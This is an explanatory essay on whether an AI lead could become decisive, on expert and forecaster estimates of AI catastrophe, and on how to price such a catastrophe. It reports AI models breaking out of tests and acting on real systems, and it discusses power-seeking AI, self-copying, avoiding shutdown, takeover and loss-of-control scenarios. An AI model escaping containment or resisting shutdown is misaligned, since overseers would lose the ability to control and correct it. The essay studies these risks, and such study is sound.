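The table assumes constant growth rates. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got bigger, because AI and robots let a country turn its output into more labour. A larger economy would then grow faster because of its size alone. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and initially grows by 6% a year, another starts at 40 and initially grows by 4%, and each growth rate stays proportional to the size of the economy. Under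 Davidson's formula, they reach 150 and 67 after ten years, and 600 and 100 after fifteen, by which time the larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%.

Trade complicates this, since countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everybody had the same AI, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the US above half, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The US and its allies already produce more than half.

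Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. A leader has to discover each new technology, while its rivals can buy the product, take it apart, hire the people who made it or steal the design. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the US. American AI companies would make a lot of money by telling German factories how to build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a US-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

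A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would get harder once AI does the research, because no human employees would be left to leak secrets or take bribes. That seems right about the research, but not about products a company has to sell abroad.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models how a head start of 3 to 24 months could become permanent. The model follows a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, and in hardware. Suppose that the quality gap and the usage gap would each shrink by 20% a year if left alone. Each gap also feeds the other, because wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI attracts more users. As long as hardware isn't a bottleneck, the lead grows if

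β × ρ > 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

where β is the strength of the effect of use on quality, and ρ is the strength of the effect of quality on use. If both are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though the technology spreads quickly and AI doesn't directly speed up its own development.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each range in the results below covers two versions of the model, one where investment responds slowly to new opportunities and one where it responds quickly. The quick version always gives the higher figure in the last column.

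| Initial lead | Runs in which the follower catches up | Runs in which the leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

Whether the follower catches up depends on the feedbacks. Making the lead eight times as long has almost no effect on this, but it does make extreme gaps more common. In the runs that fit neither column, the gap keeps growing, but the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

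These shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they can't be read as probabilities. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality widens by itself, as it might if AI automated AI research. Sytsma draws the strength of this effect evenly from −0.3 to +0.5, so it is positive in about five-eighths of all runs. A range from −0.5 to +0.3 would produce far fewer runaway leaders. The model is more useful for showing that the length of a lead alone is a poor measure of its value. It leaves out alliances and loss of control over the AI, and Sytsma warns that economic dominance is not the same as the power to coerce.

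### Spending, computing power and war games

Defence budgets are easy to compare, but they are a poor measure of the military strength a country gets for its money. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security figures, puts US military research and development at $78.1 billion in 2016, more than seven times the total for all other OECD countries. In 2025 it was about $140 billion. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. However, most of that money is meant to produce commercial software, and there is no accepted method for estimating how much military power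 it also produces.

They give an example in which spending would be a badly misleading measure of military strength. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the next decade brings a century of progress. The US is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one entered service, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of what was expected by the end of that submarine's life. The fleet might no longer be able to hide, even though it would have cost the same.

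Computing power may be a better guide. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how fast a country can run AI of a given quality, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. But ten times the computing power need not bring ten times the advantage, because some advantages arrive in jumps. If a military trap becomes visible only six moves ahead, an AI that plans six moves ahead avoids it, while one that plans five walks into it. A small improvement can therefore matter enormously at that point and hardly at all elsewhere. Armed forces also have to be able to use the AI they have. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it.

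In a war game, people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis. War games can reveal moves that planners hadn't thought of, but the designers decide in advance what each side's AI can do, so the outcome is weak evidence of how large an advantage AI would bring. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) used war games more modestly, to help write the questions for a survey of national security practitioners.

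### How rivals might respond

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses on that possibility in the case of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear stand-off. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the predicted methods range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the computing and power supplies needed for training.

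Whether a rival would attack depends on how suddenly the advantage would arrive. As an invented example, suppose retaliation for an attack would do the rival 30 units of harm, and domination by the leader would do it 100. If an attack is certain to prevent domination, the rival is better off attacking once it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. If AI improves gradually and being second does the rival only 10 units of harm, attacking always leaves it worse off. Pruet and colleagues also distinguish gentle from abrupt improvement, and add that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

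Sytsma's simulations give rivals a reason not to wait too long to act. In one set, the follower takes strong measures, such as tight controls on chips and supply chains, but only after the leader has become five times richer. When the leader's AI advantage is self-reinforcing, these measures prevent a hundredfold gap in just 12% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one, compared with 93% when it isn't.

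The more decisive a lead would be, the more likely rivals are to try to stop it. A government that counts the full value of world dominance in its prize should also count the chance of sabotage or war along the way. The weak point in the deterrence argument is that a rival has to know when to act. Important discoveries might happen inside a data centre with little to see from outside, so a rival could fail to stop a real breakthrough or could attack a project that was nowhere near one.

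I find neither extreme convincing on this evidence.

A lead in AI could well be decisive if the technology improves abruptly and rivals notice too late, but slower progress would give them years to copy it, rearm or retaliate.

### What practitioners expect AI to add

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the most detailed record of what people in national security think about this. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews. Each was offered $150. About 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, most often in the Department of Defense, the State Department or the White House.

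The sample is not representative. All respondents were based in the US, and people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Every respondent saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

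When asked where AI offers the military the most, 73% of survey respondents chose cyber defence and network resilience, and 61% chose intelligence analysis and threat prediction. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity. In a broader question about national security, just 34% chose scientific and military innovation, which is how AI might make submarines detectable. Respondents only chose from options and did not estimate how much stronger AI would make the armed forces, so the survey can't be used to measure the size of the military advantage.

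The survey does show how defences can improve yet become weaker relative to attackers. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 88% expected AI to improve defences significantly or transform them, but 57% expected it to shift the balance towards attackers. Among the 25 who answered on chemical and biological weapons, 52% thought AI favoured offence and 12% defence.

Respondents' biggest military worry, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them. They also doubted that the US could make good use of its technology, and blamed a shortage of skilled staff, incompatible data systems and slow procurement. One wrote that the military with the highest "learning rate" would win even if its AI were slightly worse.

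Of the respondents, 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the US and China, while 7% thought it would lower it. Most (61%) supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the general trade-off between speed and safety, 38% preferred a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

### The risk they expect and the risk they would accept

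The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and AI well beyond that level by 2038, though twenty people said AI would never get well beyond it. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. They answered shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in late July, that their models had broken out of tests and acted on real systems.

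Respondents thought mass death much less likely than losing control of an AI, which need not kill anyone. Of the respondents, 26% gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe uses 800 million deaths, 80 times the 10 million threshold, so the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable.

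The survey then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% said less than 1% and 26% said at least 5%, including 12% who said 20% or more. Another 24% were too unsure to name a limit.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk, and report that 61% put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions:

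| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% includes the nine people whose two answers fell in the same range, and some of them may think the risk is slightly below their limit. The survey's discussion is therefore wrong to conclude that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds what they would accept. The 34 people who put the risk at or above their limit are also less than a third of the full sample. Still, a striking number of people who have spent their careers on national security would turn down the gamble as they describe it.

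These limits are about as close as anyone has come to putting a dollar value on strategic advantage. A 1% risk of 10 million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths, or $1 trillion at the $10 million per life that US policy typically uses. A 20% risk comes to $20 trillion. By this rough measure, about a third of respondents think AI leadership is worth less than $1 trillion, and about an eighth think it is worth at least $20 trillion. Both dollar values would be higher if the catastrophe killed more than the minimum of 10 million people, and both include the economic benefits of leadership as well as the military ones.

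## How likely a catastrophe is judged to be

Any probability given for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe this century range from about 0.1% to 32% across different groups of experts and forecasters, partly because people disagree and partly because they were asked about different events.

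In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes two AI insiders. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford objects that nobody can score such forecasts. The usual method is to specify a clear outcome and a deadline and then wait, which is a poor test when the outcome is everybody's death.

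When the probabilities are small, the absence of a catastrophe also provides very little evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.08%. If none occurs by then, a person who had trusted them equally would have reason to favour the second by only 50.2% to 49.8%, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 12.

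### Asking AI researchers

The simplest way to estimate the chance of catastrophe is to ask AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked only about such outcomes resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of these answers can't be careful estimates.

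The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but weaker evidence about the risk itself. A researcher may know a lot about training models and have no special insight into whether governments would react in time, or how hard it is to kill people in remote places. Respondents to surveys like this also have little time to think and get no reward for being right.

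### A forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix both problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers.

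Accuracy was hard to reward because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize. The organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages participants to take opposing views seriously, but if the other forecasters are all wrong, it rewards people for predicting those wrong answers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that they asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For extinction, the threshold was fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, were:

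| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought most catastrophes would leave survivors. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about a quarter of their median probability of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth of theirs.

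Different expectations about AI explain only part of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AI that could fully replace human labour by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that such AI, or something with comparable effects, would arrive by then, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%.

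The medians also hide some extreme answers. The superforecasters' final median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them answered 21.9% at the first stage. In a group of 88, that answer alone would bring the mean to about 0.25%, which is about 2,500 times the final median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so neither group's record settles the argument. Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* finds that superforecasters were further off than AI experts on AI progress.

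### Why long debate changed so little

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", in which people with opposite views about AI risk worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

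Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the discussions hadn't caused the change in their estimates.

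The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the disagreement very well. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants, so the strange definition of catastrophe doesn't explain it either.

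Sceptics and concerned participants both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median sceptic thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. The sceptics also thought even a very advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and they were more optimistic about how society would respond to the danger.

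The gap between the two groups nearly disappears when the forecasts cover the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when things would go wrong and how badly. The timing still matters to a government deciding what to do this decade, because a disaster in 2060 is a very different problem from one in 2700.

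Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. News that would change one side's views often would have little effect on the other's. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harmful behaviour or lethal technology, while the concerned group's main cruxes were about progress in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

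This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Each is a "reference class", a set of past cases used to predict a new one. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collects a range of these and looks up how often each led to extinction or to the capture of humanity's resources. This approach relies less on opinion, but someone still has to judge which past cases resemble advanced AI.

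The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that an argument about the future probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Both points seem right to me, but the second is weaker because superforecasters mostly earned their records on short-term political and economic events, which have many past cases, rather than on questions like this one.

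### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The best-known step-by-step argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It breaks one route to disaster by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability that assumes all the previous claims are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that makes and carries out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
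| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it pursue the right goals is much harder than making it attractive enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems with the wrong goals seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the six probabilities can raise it that much. Adding ten percentage points to each, capped at 100%, gives almost 13%, and subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%.

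The number of steps in an argument can affect the estimate as much as the evidence does. Somebody who is unsure about every step and gives each a 50% chance will get a 1.6% probability of disaster from six steps and 0.1% from ten. The same method can also produce a high estimate. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 project argued that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If it requires six things and each has a 50% chance, the probability of disaster is 98%.

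Multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe also gives the wrong answer if each probability isn't conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, if developers fail to notice that a model has the wrong goals, regulators who rely on the same tests are more likely to miss it too. Multiplying the two groups' overall failure rates would therefore underestimate the chance that both fail.

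Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how AI could cause human extinction as a series of steps, but assign the steps no probabilities. They argue that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole chain. An AI could escape human control without causing a global disaster, and a global disaster would lead to extinction only if attempts to intervene, survive and recover all failed. They also describe several separate routes, including misuse by people, careless organisations and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Carlsmith's 5% covers only one of these routes, so it can't be the total risk from AI. Two people who go through the steps together will still find out whether they disagree about the technology, the incentives or the chance of stopping a disaster once it has begun.

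### What the 2026 panel expects

The most recent detailed forecasts come from the ninth LEAP survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same 10% threshold, overall and under the slow and rapid scenarios. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the unconditional expert figures in the middle column.

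| AI-caused catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | All things considered | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030, and by five for 2050 and 2100. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that the risk rises because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a much larger one could happen.

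Under rapid progress, the forecast probability of catastrophe rises by four percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by another five between 2050 and 2100. That is a risk of about 0.2% a year in the first period and 0.1% a year in the second, perhaps because the median expert thinks a world that survives the first few decades will have learned something about living with AI.

The slow scenario only describes progress up to 2030, so AI could still become powerful later in the century. Some of the scenario's 2% risk may come from powerful systems that arrive in 2045 or 2070. The comparison therefore shows the effect of reaching high capability early, and probably understates the difference in risk between having such AI and never having it.

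The 2026 experts also gave lower figures than the 2022 experts, who put the chance of the same kind of event at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP drew on a wider range of occupations, so the lower figures do not show that four years of AI progress reassured experts.

The survey also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%. In both scenarios, subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes leaves about five percentage points for nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else. This difference is rough, since the median expert may not be the same person for each question. But as a group, the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make the other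 dangers much better or worse.

Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe is difficult. If a faulty AI warning system starts a nuclear war, one forecaster might blame AI and another might blame nuclear weapons. Experts who attributed a high share of catastrophe risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in every route to disaster. Those who gave it a lower share thought the older dangers could kill people without it.

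#### Smaller disasters

Forecasters are much more confident that AI will cause some serious harm. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. For the median expert, that implies about a 31% chance by 2035.

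Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The threshold is low, since the crash of one full airliner would meet it. Superforecasters gave this event a slightly higher probability than the experts did, so it is hard to say that they simply don't believe in AI risk. In 2022 they were far more doubtful than the experts about harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths.

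The survey also covers harms other than deaths. The median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

At least one estimate covers a disaster larger than an airliner crash but smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, these yearly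 risks amount to a 3% and a 14% chance, respectively. Forecasts like these have a practical advantage over scenarios about the whole world because someone can test whether a model meets the condition.

#### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of the four leading models on its dashboard was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times those of the human experts. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

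When each model assumed that AI capability six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the 2030 risk rose by 42%. This change in capability is small compared with the gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, but risk again rises with capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard forecasting test in July 2026. But Alexander says the main open problem is that nobody knows how far this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, including conditional ones. The models have also learned from human-written text, some of it full of arguments and guesses about AI catastrophe. Agreement between the models and human forecasters would therefore be weak confirmation, and disagreement is hard to interpret.

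### How the question changes the answer

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public about human extinction. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. The odds format also showed people different examples of probabilities, so it's hard to know which change caused the difference. With eight billion people alive, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

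Few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. When they answer in percentages, 1% can seem like the natural way to say "very unlikely", even though it is a very high probability for the end of humanity. The experts' estimates may be skewed too. Their background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant who had gone as high as 22% suspected that others were reluctant to exceed the best-known estimates for fear of looking crazy.

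In a study presented in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The researchers used the Delphi method, whose anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with famous colleagues. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes it, experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds.

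The study's 10% for a single type of risk is more than 30 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 for AI as a whole, but the study sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same work, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A million deaths is 1/800 of the LEAP threshold, and a $100 billion loss needn't involve any deaths.

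Even the financial threshold is vague. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compares public forecasting questions about AI disasters, some of which count $1 trillion of damage as a disaster. A reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion fall in technology shares after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous would qualify. Most of the questions explicitly exclude it, but two don't.

Counting deaths also excludes some disasters. If AI systems took permanent control but kept humanity alive and comfortable, neither LEAP nor the 2022 tournament would count it as a catastrophe. The 2023 survey of researchers included a question that did count this outcome. A forecaster could therefore consistently answer 5% in LEAP and 20% in the survey.

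Misreadings add to the confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, described 23% as the average expert's "chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the figure was an expected share of panelists.

### Who answers

Most AI researchers who receive a survey about the future of AI don't answer it. The 2022 predecessor of Grace and colleagues' survey had a response rate of 17%. If those who replied gave an average risk of 10%, and the other 83% would have said 1%, the average across everyone surveyed would be about 2.5%. Nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think, so the respondents' average could also be too low, but worried people are probably more willing to answer a questionnaire about extinction.

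A tournament or panel that selects its experts avoids some of this, but its results then depend on which experts it selects. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as one of the world's most serious dangers, so part of the gap between "experts" and "superforecasters" may be a gap between two social circles. Participants in the 2023 project seem to have sensed this themselves, since one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

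The estimate at the high end comes from a February 2026 survey of people who attended a meeting on existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who attend such a meeting are likely to be worried about these risks already.

Forecasters with good records also disagree. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group whose members mostly earned their places through accurate predictions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover needn't kill anyone, but the different definitions are unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold difference. Samotsvety acknowledges that it recruited some members through social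 connections and leans towards effective altruism as a result, and most of its forecasters had read Carlsmith.

It is difficult to tell how much experts' estimates of catastrophe risk reflect their expertise and how much they reflect who chooses to enter the field. People convinced that AI could kill everybody have a very good reason to study the subject for years, while those who find the arguments silly usually work on something else.

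## What a catastrophe would cost

Estimates of the cost of human extinction range from about $500 trillion to $80,000 trillion, depending mostly on the dollar value assigned to each life.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments usually put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people pay to reduce a small risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though none of them has put a price on any particular person's life.

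Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers can estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying by asking them or by looking at what they do, such as buying smoke alarms or demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

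*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method to AI, valuing each life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to the person who faces it. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000. But it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, so Jones spreads the payment over the 10 to 20 years in which the disaster might happen. The payment is then roughly 5–10% of income a year.

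The value of a statistical life also depends on income. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites research in which 1% more income raises this value by 0.5% to 1%. An analyst who used local values would therefore count an American death as several times worse than an Indian one. The difference may accurately reflect what people can afford to pay to reduce their risk of dying, but it is a questionable basis for ranking deaths.

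### Why the figure may fail for large risks

A person who doesn't have $10 million can't pay it to avoid certain death. The same problem appears at much lower risks. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. If γ is 2, the value Jones uses, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

Suppose a person with that γ consumes $56,000 a year and has a life worth $10 million by the usual measure. To remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would give up about $980 of this year's consumption, close to the $1,000 that simple multiplication predicts. To remove a 1% risk, they would give up about $36,000 rather than the predicted $100,000, because the last part of the payment would come out of food and rent. If they could pay over ten years, the total would rise to about $85,000. Simple multiplication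 is therefore a decent approximation for a 1% risk if people can spread the payment over ten years, but it becomes less accurate as the risk grows.

Multiplying by the population also assumes that losing everybody is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that people's willingness to pay follows this rule, and looks at government spending on asteroid defence. On a rough estimate, the US spent $3 billion (probably an overestimate) and halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would destroy all or a large part of the country. Over ten years, this saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation, which implies a value of around $0.75 million per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as the benchmark for a disaster ten years away.

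The US response to Covid-19 gives a similar result. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Jones offers this as a precedent for large spending on AI safety. But 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If giving that up had eliminated a 0.3% risk of death, the implied value of a life would be only $1.1 million.

Neither case proves that people think their lives are worth so little. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Voters may not know what a reasonable budget for a one-in-a-million risk is. Asteroid defence also protects every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Chevalier thinks this problem could be worse with AI, because if one country makes a large sacrifice to restrain its AI development, others might respond by taking more risks.

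Valuing lives this way also assigns zero cost to disasters that kill nobody, such as the mass unemployment or extreme concentration of power that Lashkari mentions.

### Estimates of the damage itself

Another approach is to find a past disaster that resembles the imagined one and look up what it cost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, do this in the *Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works on advanced AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of it, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. Among them were:

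| Scenario | Estimated cost | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals "billions" | $3 billion | The scenario's own wording |
| AI email tools make Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Treatment costs for an extra 1% of US adults |
| AI causes three months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet, at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour |
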